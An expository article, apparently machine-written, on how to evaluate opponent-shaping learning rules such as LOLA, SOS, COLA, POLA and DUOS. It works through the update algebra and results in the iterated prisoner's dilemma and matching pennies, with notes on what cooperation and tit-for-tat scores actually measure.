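# Testing whether opponent-shaping methods produce cooperation: the standard games and how well the results hold up

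## What a shaping experiment claims and what has to be measured

Opponent shaping is a family of learning rules in which an agent chooses its own updates partly for their effect on what other agents learn next. The idea comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards by trial and error while other programs do the same. It matters most in general-sum games, where the players' interests only partly align. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets a higher reward by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

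Learners that ignore each other's learning mostly end up defecting, even when they play the same game repeatedly. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that led learners to cooperate when they all used it. Most of the evidence for LOLA and its several successors comes from the same few small games: the iterated prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies, stag hunt, chicken, and a grid game about collecting coins. "Cooperation" can mean different things in these reports, for reasons that can be seen in the update rule.

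### From the naive learner to LOLA

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its parameters are the numbers that fix it. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two players' parameters and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for player 1's return, the expected sum of its rewards with later rewards discounted. A naive learner climbs the gradient of its own return and treats the other player as fixed:

Δθ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁

Here δ is the step size and ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁. If the other player is also learning, θ₂ will have changed by the next step, and the naive learner's update does not account for that change.

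A LOLA agent maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) instead, its return after the opponent has taken one naive step Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂. To first order this is V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁. The opponent's step depends on θ₁, because the opponent's gradient depends on how player 1 plays, so player 1 can differentiate through it. The published update is

Δθ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The second part is the shaping term. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017), the post that announced the method, explains it with two players, Alice and Bob. The term multiplies the effect of a change in Bob's policy on Alice's return by the effect of Alice's policy on Bob's learning step. This product gives the direction in which Alice can change her policy so that Bob's next step increases her return. The constant η is the look-ahead rate, the learning rate that Alice assumes Bob uses, which may differ from his actual rate.

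The published LOLA formula omits one term of the full derivative. Player 1's parameters affect the product (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁ through both the opponent's step Δθ₂ and the gradient ∇₂V₁, but the formula includes only the derivative through the step. Foerster and colleagues dropped the other term deliberately, to focus on shaping the direction of the opponent's step. Some later implementations keep it, so two programs called LOLA can compute different updates.

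Three successors to LOLA recur below. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) presents SOS (Stable Opponent Shaping), which restores the dropped term and scales down the shaping term where it would push the players off a stable resting point of the game. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) presents COLA (Consistent LOLA), which stops assuming that the opponent is naive and trains a pair of update functions until each is the right shaping response to the other. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) presents POLA (Proximal LOLA), which penalises distance between policies rather than parameters, so that different parameters encoding the same behaviour should receive the same update.

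### The update in a two-by-two game

In a symmetric game with two actions, played once, the whole rule fits on a line. Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose the first action. Let player 1's payoffs be a when both choose the first action, b when player 1 chooses the first and player 2 the second, c for the reverse, and d when both choose the second. Then

V₁ = apq + bp(1 − q) + c(1 − p)q + d(1 − p)(1 − q)

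and with k = a − b − c + d this rearranges to

V₁ = d + (b − d)p + (c − d)q + kpq

By symmetry V₂ is the same expression with p and q exchanged. The pieces of the LOLA update follow at once: ∂V₁/∂p = (b − d) + kq, ∂V₁/∂q = (c − d) + kp, and ∂²V₂/∂p∂q = k. Player 1 therefore moves p in proportion to

(b − d) + kq + ηk[(c − d) + kp]

The expression (b − d) + kq is player 1's present advantage from playing the first action rather than the second, and it is the only thing a naive learner follows. k is how much that advantage changes when the opponent switches from the second action to the first. Because the game is symmetric, player 1's behaviour changes the opponent's incentive in the same way, so a small rise in p changes the opponent's next step by ηk per unit of p. The expression (c − d) + kp is what player 1 gains when the opponent plays the first action more often.

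In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of Foerster and colleagues, each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 0 and the player it betrays gets −3. With cooperation as the first action, k = −1 + 3 − 0 − 2 = 0. The shaping term is therefore zero, the update is −1 everywhere, and LOLA agents defect exactly as naive learners do. In a single round with these payoffs, player 1's action doesn't change the opponent's incentive to defect. Any cooperation LOLA reaches in this game must come from repetition, which lets a player's later moves depend on the other's earlier ones.

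Other payoffs give a different result. With a = 3, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 2, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and k = 1. If η = 1.5, the update becomes 1 + q + 1.5p, which is positive for every p and q. Two LOLA agents therefore learn to cooperate fully in a one-round game where defection always gives a higher payoff, and each gets 3 instead of 2. But a LOLA agent's update is also positive against a player who always defects (q = 0), so it still learns to cooperate and ends with 0, when defecting would have given it 2. Anyone who measured only the joint return of two LOLA agents would count the method as a success and miss this loss.

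Restoring the dropped term changes the result here as well. It adds ηk[(b − d) + kp], and the update in the same game becomes −2 + q + 3p. Two players who start with equal probabilities of cooperating now reach cooperation only if that probability is above one half, and they move to defection if it is below.

The example also exposes a weakness of working directly with probabilities. At η = 1.5 the opponent's anticipated step is 1.5(p − 2), a fall of at least 1.5 in a quantity that lies between 0 and 1. Implementations usually avoid this by learning an unrestricted number x and setting p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the sigmoid function. The update for x is then

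Δx = δ p(1 − p) { (b − d) + kq + η[q(1 − q)]² k[(c − d) + kp] }

The factor outside the braces slows all learning near p = 0 and p = 1. The factor [q(1 − q)]² weakens only the shaping term. It is 1/16 when the opponent plays both actions equally often and about 1/123 when q = 0.9, and the shaping term nearly vanishes when the opponent is almost deterministic. In the example above, two players who start at one half now need a look-ahead rate above 9.6 to move towards cooperation. Both the starting policy and the choice of parameters therefore affect how much shaping occurs.

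The effect of a look-ahead rate also depends on the scale of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by ten makes the naive part of the update ten times larger and the shaping term a hundred times larger, so a look-ahead rate means little if the payoffs aren't given with it. It also matters whether the rate applies to the discounted return or the normalised return, which is the discounted return multiplied by one minus the discount factor and can be read as an average payoff per round. At a discount factor of 0.96, a look-ahead rate of 1 on the discounted return equals a rate of 25 on the normalised return.

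### Three claims

Papers on opponent shaping make three claims that the word "cooperation" tends to blur:

1. Two copies of the method reach a high joint return.
2. The policies they reach are reciprocal: each cooperates if the other cooperates and withholds cooperation if it does not.
3. The method changes what a different learner comes to do.

The average return of both players is the right measure of joint success, and researchers usually take it in self-play, where an agent meets a copy that uses the same learning rule. Self-play is an awkward test for LOLA, because each agent's update assumes a naive partner and in self-play neither partner is naive. Letcher and colleagues illustrated the problem with a small game in which two riders on a tandem choose forces x and y. The first rider's loss is (x + y)² − 2x and the second's is (x + y)² − 2y, so each wants the total force to be small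 but gains from their own pedalling. Naive gradient steps settle where x + y = 1, and the two losses add up to 0. Two LOLA agents (with the dropped term restored, and a rate of 0.1 for both the step and the look-ahead) settle where x + y = 4/3, and the losses add up to 8/9, because each rider pushes harder in the expectation that the other will give way. Correcting the false assumption about the partner does not necessarily solve the problem, since Willi and colleagues proved that update functions with a correct view of each other can also fail to preserve resting points like x + y = 1.

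A high joint return does not establish reciprocity. Two players who always cooperate earn exactly what two tit-for-tat players earn (tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move). Neither pair ever meets a defection, so their returns don't show how they would respond to one. With COLA, Willi and colleagues obtained near-optimal total payoff in the iterated prisoner's dilemma from policies that were not tit-for-tat. The distinction matters because a selfish learner can exploit a partner who always cooperates but has a reason to cooperate with one who reciprocates.

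Experimenters measure reciprocity by testing how an agent responds to scripted partners, which are hand-written programs with fixed behaviour. Zhao and colleagues tested their trained agents against a partner that always defects, and POLA agents mostly defected in return. That result rules out unconditional cooperation, but an agent that always defects would also pass this test. To rule out constant defection, the experimenter can check for high return in self-play or add a scripted partner that always cooperates, which would also reveal an agent that exploits cooperation. If a policy depends only on the last round, the experimenter can instead read the probability of cooperation after each possible outcome directly from the policy.

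Any threshold for reciprocity should be checked against the game's payoffs. In a short summary of their simplest experiments, Zhao and colleagues counted a pair of agents as having found tit-for-tat if they earned over 80% of the best joint reward and each cooperated with probability below 0.65 after the other had defected. They call these thresholds somewhat arbitrary and also give the full probabilities. The 0.65 threshold is lenient. At one of the settings they used, a player gains 0.335 by defecting and receives 0.665 whenever its partner cooperates. Suppose the partner always cooperates after cooperation and does so 64% of the time after defection. Defecting then reduces the player's expected reward in the next round by at most 0.36 × 0.665, or about 0.24, which is less than the 0.335 it gained, yet this partner would meet the criterion. At these payoffs, the probability of cooperation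 after defection has to fall below about one half before a selfish learner has reason to cooperate.

To show that an agent can influence a different learner, an experiment needs cross-play, in which the agent plays partners from other training runs or with other learning rules. It also needs a control, because a learner can come to cooperate without another player's updates shaping it. A fixed tit-for-tat player can serve as the control, since cooperation is the best reply to it. To separate the effect of the agent's changing policy from the effect of a good final policy, the experimenter can freeze the agent and run the same opponent against it again.

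Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. Their method, DUOS, uses a learned update rule that takes only the agent's own payoffs and its record of play as input. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner played 50 matches of 20 rounds against DUOS, which updated after every match. By the last match, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds. They then reset the naive learner to its starting policy and let it learn against DUOS's final policy, held fixed from the first match. Cooperation in the last match fell to 14.1%. It was lower against the fixed policy in all five training runs of DUOS.

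This is good evidence that the result depended on the sequence of policies and that the final policy alone could not have produced it. It leaves two other explanations open. First, another fixed policy, perhaps one from the middle of the run, might have done better than DUOS's final policy, which cooperated in only 16.4% of rounds against the naive learner and so was a poor candidate for teaching cooperation. Second, any learner's policy changes over time, and those changes affect its partner whether or not the update rule takes them into account. Freezing the policy tests whether adaptation matters, but testing whether the shaping term matters requires another comparison. For a gradient method such as LOLA, that missing comparison is the same agent with the look-ahead rate set to zero, which turns it back into a naive learner.

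Influencing a learner does not necessarily benefit it. The naive learner in the DUOS experiment averaged 0.90 per round over the 50 matches, compared with 1.15 when it played the frozen policy, in a game where mutual cooperation gives each player 3. Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes a similar outcome for M-FOS, a method that treats each whole episode as one move in a larger game. Against an opponent that could see its next policy and prepare a near-best reply, M-FOS averaged −0.71, better than the −1 of mutual cooperation. In what game theorists call extortion, M-FOS usually but not always punished defection and rewarded cooperation, so the opponent did best by cooperating but still scored lower than M-FOS.

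The same rule can behave quite differently in self-play. Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds, and copies from different training runs behaved similarly. In the coin game, DUOS had the best self-play score of the five methods tested, but Lee and colleagues found that the rule it learned there had become ordinary policy-gradient learning, with no shaping.

### What a reader should look for

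Since the shaping term depends on both players' starting policies, experimenters should report how they drew those policies and show every training run, including those that ended in defection. For neural networks, reporting the starting probabilities is not enough, because the result of an update also depends on the weights that encode them. Zhao and colleagues applied one LOLA update to each of two sets of network weights that encoded the same policy and got very different policies.

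A shaping experiment involves three learning rates: the agent's own step size, its look-ahead rate, and the rate at which the opponent actually learns. Experiments often tie these rates together, as Willi and colleagues did for simplicity. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but it cannot show what happens when an agent misjudges how fast its opponent learns. A convincing test reports the payoff scale and varies the rates separately, because success at a single tuned setting is a much weaker result than success over a range.

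The opponents should include copies of the agent, agents from other training runs, naive learners and at least one rival method. Experimenters should also report what information each side receives. The original version of LOLA uses the opponent's parameters. A variant with opponent modelling instead estimates the opponent's policy from its observed actions, which OpenAI acknowledged could make learning unstable. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, DUOS received only its own payoffs and the record of play, while M-FOS and the naive learner received the opponent's policy after every match. A ranking under such conditions reflects differences in information as well as method.

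Besides the frozen agent and the zero look-ahead rate, another useful control is a game in which agents should not cooperate. Zhao and colleagues lowered the reward for cooperating until two cooperators did worse than two defectors, and every method they tried defected. If a method had still cooperated, its success in the real dilemma would have looked like a general bias towards cooperating.

Independent reproduction is the rarest of these checks. Lee and colleagues wrote down nearly all their pass criteria before running the baseline methods. LOLA with exact gradients came within 0.02 of its published score in the prisoner's dilemma. Two later methods, LOQA and Advantage Alignment, failed their checks, and the team left both out of the tournament.

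## The iterated prisoner's dilemma: running the test and reading the result

Most papers on opponent shaping test their methods on the iterated prisoner's dilemma first. The game is small enough to compute every return exactly, so the result need not include sampling error. Interpreting the result is harder, because quite different policies can earn the same return.

### The game and its exact return

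Later papers mostly copy the version that Foerster and colleagues used, with the payoffs given earlier and a discount factor γ of 0.96. A reward t rounds ahead counts 0.96ᵗ times as much as a reward now. Each player has a memory-one policy, which consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the last round. Those outcomes are CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move written first. Tit-for-tat cooperates on the opening move, after CC and after DC.

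Two such policies turn the game into a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present one. Let p and q with subscript s be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 cooperate when the last round ended in state s, with player 1's move written first. The players choose independently, so the row of the transition matrix M for state s is

( pₛqₛ, pₛ(1 − qₛ), (1 − pₛ)qₛ, (1 − pₛ)(1 − qₛ) )

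The opening probabilities give a vector u of chances for the first round in the same way. If r = (−1, −3, 0, −2) lists player 1's payoffs in the four states, its normalised return is

V₁ = (1 − γ) uᵀ (I − γM)⁻¹ r

The inverse equals I + γM + γ²M² + …, which adds up all future rounds. For player 2, only r changes, to (−1, 0, −3, −2). Standard software can differentiate this expression twice, which is all that LOLA's exact update requires.

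The order of the states is easy to get wrong. Player 2 sees each round with the moves reversed, so its response to its own CD belongs in the row for DC. A program that omits this swap turns a tit-for-tat player 2 into one that repeats its own last move. Self-play does not reveal the mistake, because two tit-for-tat players still score −1, but a test with a constant defector as player 1 does. The defector should get −1.92 and tit-for-tat −2.04, because only the first round differs from mutual defection, whereas the faulty program returns 0 and −3. The payoffs also need checking. The appendix of Willi and colleagues prints the pair (0, −3) for both outcomes where only one player cooperates, which must be a misprint, since their text refers to the usual payoffs.

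### How memory makes cooperation pay

In a single round with these payoffs the constant k is 0 and LOLA's shaping term vanishes, as the previous section worked out. Put another way, each act of cooperation costs the player 1 and gives the other player 2, whatever the other does. This makes the repeated game easy to analyse. Let C₁ and C₂ be the shares of rounds in which each player cooperates, with later rounds discounted. Then

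V₁ = −2 − C₁ + 2C₂ and V₂ = −2 − C₂ + 2C₁

Suppose player 1 responds only to player 2's last move. It cooperates with probability g after a defection and g + ρ after cooperation, so ρ measures how strongly it copies. Tit-for-tat has ρ = 1, and a player who ignores the opponent has ρ = 0. If player 2 cooperates in a round where it would have defected, it loses 1 in that round but raises player 1's chance of cooperating in the next round by ρ, which is worth 2ρ to player 2. After discounting, player 2 gains from cooperating when 2γρ > 1, or ρ > 1/(2γ), which is about 0.52.

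The threshold holds whatever policy player 2 uses. If player 1 opens with cooperation with probability x, then C₁ = (1 − γ)x + γ(g + ρC₂), and therefore

V₂ = constant + (2γρ − 1)C₂

Player 2 does best by always defecting below the threshold and by always cooperating above it. At the threshold, its return is the same whatever it does.

A naive player 1 will not raise ρ to that level. For example, if the opponent cooperates with fixed probability q, the gradient of V₁ is −γ with respect to g and −γq with respect to ρ, so a naive learner lowers both. LOLA's shaping term adds nothing to the first gradient and 2ηγ(2 − γρ) to the second, where η is the look-ahead rate. LOLA therefore lowers g and raises ρ whenever η is greater than q/(4 − 2γρ), which is 1/8 if the opponent cooperates half the time and player 1 does not yet copy at all. This moves player 1 toward tit-for-tat, with less unconditional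 cooperation and more copying. Once both players copy strongly enough, each one's ordinary gradient favours cooperation and shaping is no longer needed.

This result comes from algebra for a simplified opponent, not from a simulation of two learners. The rate of 1/8 applies when the return is normalised and the updates act directly on probabilities. Policies parameterised by log-odds or neural networks need different rates.

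Lee and colleagues used different payoffs, giving each player 3 for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating alone, 5 for defecting alone and 1 for mutual defection. Here k = 3 − 0 − 5 + 1 = −1, so no rescaling turns one game into the other. In a single round, LOLA's update is −1 − q − η(4 − p), where p is player 1's probability of cooperating, and the shaping term now pushes towards defection.

In the repeated game, the threshold for ρ depends on what the players are already doing. Suppose both players cooperate every round, but one would copy a defection with strength ρ. The other player would gain 2 by defecting once and lose 3ρ in the next round, so it has a reason to keep cooperating only if ρ exceeds 2/(3γ), or 0.69 at a discount factor of 0.96. If both players defect every round instead, the other player would lose 1 by cooperating once and gain 4ρ in the next round, which is worthwhile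 if ρ exceeds 0.26. A player who cooperates every time after cooperation and 40% of the time after defection has ρ = 0.6. That is enough to sustain cooperation with the payoffs used by Foerster and colleagues, but not with those used by Lee and colleagues.

### What the gradient methods reached

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners and pairs of LOLA agents 50 times each. The agents used exact gradients from the value formula in one version and gradients estimated from batches of 4,000 sampled games in the other. The figures are for the end of training, with standard deviations over runs in brackets.

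| Pair | Gradients | Return per round | %TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | exact | −1.98 (0.14) | 20.8 |
| LOLA | exact | −1.06 (0.19) | 81.0 |
| Naive | sampled | −1.98 (0.00) | 20.0 |
| LOLA | sampled | −1.17 (0.34) | 66.4 |

The large difference between the methods does not depend on one implementation. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), which introduced M-FOS, reports −1.09 for two LOLA agents and −1.98 for two naive learners.

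With these payoffs, averaging the formulas for V₁ and V₂ shows that the average return equals −2 plus the share of moves in which the players cooperated, with later rounds discounted. A return of −1.06 therefore means 94% cooperation. The other returns correspond to 83% for LOLA with sampled gradients and 2% for the naive learners. We can't tell from the average return what either player was responding to.

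The standard deviations help show how results varied between runs. If one naive run in fifty had ended in full cooperation and the other 49 in full defection, the mean and standard deviation would match the published values of −1.98 and 0.14. Such a run is plausible, since two naive learners who happen to start out copying each other strongly have reason to cooperate. For LOLA with exact gradients, a mixture of complete successes and complete failures with the published mean would have a standard deviation of 0.24. The published value of 0.19 suggests that a few runs did badly while the rest came close to −1, but confirming this would require the results of the individual runs.

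Letcher and colleagues repeated the test with SOS. They ran 300 training episodes with a step size of 1 and the same discount factor, and drew the starting parameters from a normal distribution centred on a 50% chance of cooperation. SOS mostly reached tit-for-tat, with average losses close to 1 (a loss is a payoff with its sign reversed). Its final policies and losses were almost identical to LOLA's.

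The comparison also included LookAhead, which helps identify what caused the cooperation. A LookAhead agent predicts the opponent's next naive step, as LOLA does, but treats that step as fixed when it computes its own update, so it doesn't try to influence the opponent's learning. LookAhead agents mostly defected, as did naive learners and two other methods designed for stable learning in games. The cooperation of LOLA and SOS in this game therefore depended on the shaping term, not on prediction alone.

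SOS also gives some evidence that cooperation lasts without further shaping. It shrinks the shaping term towards zero as the players' own gradients vanish, and Letcher and colleagues proved that, for small step sizes, it can settle only where those gradients are zero. Naive learners placed at such a point would stay there. The proof does not strictly cover a step size of 1, but the result agrees with the calculation above, in which a partner with ρ over 0.52 gives even a naive learner a reason to cooperate.

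COLA's near-optimal payoff at a look-ahead rate of 1.0 is harder to interpret. Willi and colleagues write in their introduction that COLA does not find tit-for-tat in this game, but in their results they call its strategy qualitatively similar to tit-for-tat, only noisier. Both descriptions could fit a policy that sometimes answers defection with defection. Whether such a policy counts as reciprocal depends on the size of ρ, so the five probabilities are more informative than either description.

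The iterated prisoner's dilemma is also a poor test of COLA's central idea. Willi and colleagues measured how far COLA's two update functions were from being the right responses to each other, and the gap stayed large in this game. At a look-ahead rate of 0.03 it was 0.16, compared with 0.002 for ordinary LOLA. At a rate of 1.0 it was 1.06, far better than the 381 they measured for a version of LOLA with four levels of reasoning, but still high compared with COLA's gaps in the other games. COLA's high payoff here is therefore weak evidence of what consistent shaping would achieve.

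### The tit-for-tat score

LOLA is known more for the strategy it found than for the return it earned. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) still describes the result as a spontaneous rediscovery of tit-for-tat. This claim is usually based on the %TFT scores, which Foerster and colleagues describe as the probability that agents play tit-for-tat.

That description cannot mean the share of runs in which both players learned tit-for-tat. Two tit-for-tat players each earn −1, so if 20.8% of the naive pairs had played it, the mean return would have been at least −1.79, even if every other pair had defected in every round. The published mean is lower, at −1.98.

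A likely explanation is that the score counts partial agreement with tit-for-tat. Constant defection agrees with tit-for-tat in two of the five situations, after CD and after DD, so scoring each player separately would give 40%. If a situation counts only when both players do what tit-for-tat would do, two constant defectors agree with it only after mutual defection, which is one situation in five, or 20%. This is exactly the score of the naive learners with sampled gradients.

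The same rule would give 40% to two players who always cooperate. It would give 60% to two players who use grim trigger, meaning they cooperate in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and otherwise defect. One grim-trigger pair and 49 defecting pairs would average 20.8%, which is the other naive score. The rule fits the scores well, but it is inferred from them, and other rules might fit as well.

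If the reconstruction is right, LOLA's 81.0 is not the percentage of runs that found tit-for-tat, because a batch in which half the pairs played tit-for-tat and the other half grim trigger would score 80%. The plots of the final policies in all 50 runs are better evidence of which strategy the players learned. After a round in which only one player had defected, the betrayed player usually defected next and the defector usually cooperated. Two grim trigger players would both have defected, so the plots support tit-for-tat for most LOLA runs.

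Even these probabilities need careful interpretation, because the gradient for each response is proportional to how often its situation arises. Once both players cooperate from the first move, they almost never face a defection, so training almost stops changing how they respond to one. Their final probabilities of cooperating after a defection are largely the ones they had when cooperation took over, and further training does little to maintain them. Researchers who report the five probabilities should also report how often each situation occurred.

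### Telling policies apart

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tests language-model agents in ten-round games with four scripted partners. One partner plays tit-for-tat, one chooses at random, one always cooperates and one always defects. Researchers can run the same test on learned policies.

The table below gives the normalised return of five fixed policies, calculated with the matrix formula using the payoffs of Foerster and colleagues and γ = 0.96. The random partner cooperates half the time.

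| Policy | Against its copy | Always cooperates | Always defects | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.04 | −1.52 |
| Grim trigger | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.04 | −1.08 |
| Always cooperate | −1.00 | −1.00 | −3.00 | −2.00 |
| Always defect | −2.00 | 0.00 | −2.00 | −1.00 |
| Extortion | −2.00 | −0.71 | −2.00 | −1.36 |

Self-play separates these five policies into only two groups, and three of them score −1. Pairing each of those three with a constant defector distinguishes the unconditional cooperator from the other two. Separating tit-for-tat from grim trigger requires the random partner, because only tit-for-tat goes back to cooperating when its partner does. The random partner would not be enough by itself, because a player who ignored it and cooperated 52% of the time would match tit-for-tat's score of −1.52.

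The last row of the table shows an extortion policy, which takes the larger share of any gain over mutual defection. Such policies exist because, as William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012, a fixed policy in this game can force a linear relation between the two players' scores, whatever the opponent does. With the payoffs used here, a simple extortion policy defects on the first move and after each defection by the opponent, and cooperates with probability ρ after the opponent cooperates. The extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection score of −2 is then always (2 − γρ)/(2γρ − 1) times the opponent's gain. The policy in the table has ρ = 0.744, which makes the ratio 3.

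An opponent who always cooperates with this extortioner gets −1.57, while the extortioner gets −0.71. The opponent would get −2 by always defecting, so cooperating is still its best reply. The extortioner's copying strength is above 0.52, the same threshold that makes tit-for-tat work. Unlike tit-for-tat, the extortioner never cooperates first and doesn't return about a quarter of its opponent's cooperation.

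M-FOS also averaged −0.71, the same as the extortioner, in the earlier experiment against an opponent that prepared a near-best reply. Lu and colleagues found that the possible payoffs against its policy lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS. This line is stronger evidence of extortion than the average, which many policies could produce. Against a naive learner, M-FOS scored higher, at −0.51, while the learner scored −2.14. A player who always defects gets at least −2, so no fixed policy can hold a well-chosen reply below that. Lu and colleagues saw M-FOS alternate between an extortion-like policy and defection, which kept the learner from settling on a good response.

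A joint return can hide exploitation. An extortioner and its cooperating victim average −1.14, slightly better than the −1.17 that LOLA gets with sampled gradients. Researchers therefore need to report each player's return separately, along with the responses to scripted partners.

### The effect of small errors

Learned policies always have some chance of error, because the usual sigmoid function can bring a probability close to 0 or 1 but never exactly there. Even a log-odds value of 4.6 leaves a 1% chance of the wrong move. Tit-for-tat is unusually sensitive to such errors. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other defects in the next round, and they then take turns defecting until another error occurs. That error may restore mutual cooperation or lead to mutual defection.

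If each intended move goes wrong with probability ε, both players' share of cooperation is

C = [(1 − γ)(1 − ε) + γε] / [1 − γ(1 − 2ε)]

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.96, C is 0.0492/0.0592, or 0.83, and the return is −1.17. As the discount factor approaches 1, C falls to one half and the return to −1.5, because in the long run all four outcomes become equally common. Much of the damage doesn't show up in the discounted figures, because the players start out cooperating and the early rounds count most. An error rate of 0.27% would lower the return from −1 to −1.06, the same return as LOLA with exact gradients. These, too, are calculations, not measurements.

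The 1% example happens to give the same mean as LOLA with sampled gradients, but noise is probably not the main reason for LOLA's result. Tit-for-tat pairs with the same error rate would all have nearly the same expected return, whereas the published runs had a standard deviation of 0.34. Outright failure in a minority of runs fits that spread much better. If 83% of runs had ended in full cooperation and 17% in full defection, the standard deviation would have been 0.38.

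Errors also change which policy looks best. Two players who always cooperate, apart from errors in 1% of moves, earn −1.01, more than two tit-for-tat players with the same error rate, although anyone could exploit them. A more forgiving reciprocator avoids most of the loss that errors cause tit-for-tat players, and is harder to exploit than a player who always cooperates. If both players intend to cooperate after every cooperation and 40% of the time after a defection, they earn −1.02 with 1% errors. Their copying strength is about 0.59, still above the threshold, so a selfish partner does best by cooperating with them. This policy would score lower than tit-for-tat on a measure of closeness to tit-for-tat, even though it copes better with errors.

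Experimenters can test for this directly by forcing one defection in a trained pair and counting the rounds until both players cooperate again. Two exact tit-for-tat players never recover, while the forgiving pair takes two and a half rounds on average if no further errors occur.

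## Matching pennies, stag hunt and chicken: what each can and cannot show

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, players have to find cooperation and then resist the temptation to abandon it. Three other small games separate these two problems. Matching pennies has no cooperative outcome. Stag hunt has one that neither player is tempted to abandon. In chicken, each player is tempted to stop cooperating, but the outcome is disastrous if both do.

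The calculations below apply LOLA's 2017 formula to a single round of each game. Unless noted otherwise, they assume small steps and updates that act directly on probabilities. Most published experiments use repeated versions of the games, so the calculations explain the direction of their results better than the size.

### Matching pennies: damping a cycle

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 to player 2 if they differ. The game is zero-sum: one player's gain is always the other's loss, so the pair's average return is zero whatever they do. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The only Nash equilibrium of this game is for each player to show heads with probability 1/2.

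Let x and y be the amounts by which the two players' probabilities of heads exceed one half. Then V₁ = 4xy and V₂ = −4xy, and two naive learners update by

Δx = 4δy and Δy = −4δx

Player 1 moves towards whatever player 2 favours, and player 2 moves away from whatever player 1 favours. They circle the equilibrium at 50/50, but because each step is a straight line, they also move further from it. With step size δ, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + 16δ² per update. When δ = 0.1, the distance grows by about 8% per update until the players reach the edge of the square of possible policies.

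For player 1, the shaping term multiplies ∂V₁/∂q = 4x by ∂²V₂/∂p∂q = −4. Player 2's term works out in the same way, and the LOLA updates are

Δx = δ(4y − 16ηx) and Δy = δ(−4x − 16ηy)

The new terms pull each player back towards showing heads half the time. If player 1 shows heads too often, player 2's next step will be towards tails, which lowers player 1's payoff, and LOLA's update includes that loss in advance. Foerster and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their result, that exploiting an opponent's deviation raises the agent's payoff now but leaves it more exploitable after the opponent's next step.

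The squared distance is now multiplied by (1 − 16δη)² + 16δ² at each step. If both rates are 0.1, this factor is 0.87, and the players spiral inwards. With δ = 0.1, they do so only if the look-ahead rate η is between about 0.05 and 1.2. A lower rate is too weak to stop the outward spiral, and a higher one makes the players overshoot the equilibrium and land farther from it than they started. If an experimenter sets the two rates equal, both must be below 1/4.

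LOLA does not move the equilibrium in matching pennies. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) points out that in zero-sum games the LOLA update vanishes at the same points as the naive update, but the two behave differently around those points. Matching pennies therefore tests whether learners can settle at a point that naive learners circle.

### What LOLA achieved in matching pennies

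Foerster and colleagues used repeated matching pennies with memory-one policies and ran each pair of agents 50 times. With exact gradients, LOLA agents scored 98.8% for playing the Nash strategy and naive learners scored 0.0%. With sampled gradients, LOLA agents scored 93.2% and naive learners 13.2%. The naive learners ended with nearly deterministic policies, which another deterministic policy can easily exploit.

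All four mean returns were necessarily zero, so the spread of returns is more informative. The standard deviation of returns was 0.02 for LOLA and 0.37 for naive learners with exact gradients, and 0.06 and 0.19 with sampled gradients. A percentage of Nash play also depends on how close to one half a probability must be to count as Nash play, since a learned probability almost never equals one half exactly. A plot of the final probabilities, which Foerster and colleagues also give, avoids the need to choose a threshold.

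Foerster and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9 in this experiment, compared with 0.96 in the prisoner's dilemma and the coin game, because they found that learning was more stable with the lower value. This choice is awkward because self-play in this game is only useful for testing stability, so the 98.8% comes from a setting chosen for the property under test. The discount factor doesn't explain the gap between LOLA and naive learners, since both played with the same one.

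The scale of the returns may be part of the reason. At the same learning rates, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.96 makes the naive part of the update about 2.5 times as large and the shaping part about 6 times as large, and large updates overshoot. Lu and colleagues kept the discount factor at 0.96 but used a learning rate of 0.1, a tenth of their rate for the prisoner's dilemma. In their plots, a LOLA agent paired with a naive learner still approached the equilibrium, so the damping does not depend on a discount factor of 0.9.

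One LOLA player is also enough for convergence in the single-round game. If player 2 is naive, the shaping term pulls only player 1's x towards one half, but the cycle keeps turning player 2's deviation into a deviation by player 1, which the shaping term can shrink. Larger groups show a similar effect. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulates populations that play rock-paper-scissors, a three-action relative of matching pennies. Purely naive populations remained a mix of near-deterministic players, whose numbers eventually cycled. LOLA learners quickly brought the whole population to the Nash strategy, even when 70% of its members were naive.

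### Prediction does the same job as shaping

Matching pennies has a more serious limitation as a test. LookAhead predicts the opponent's step without trying to influence it. It adds only one term to the naive gradient, the term that Foerster and colleagues dropped from LOLA.

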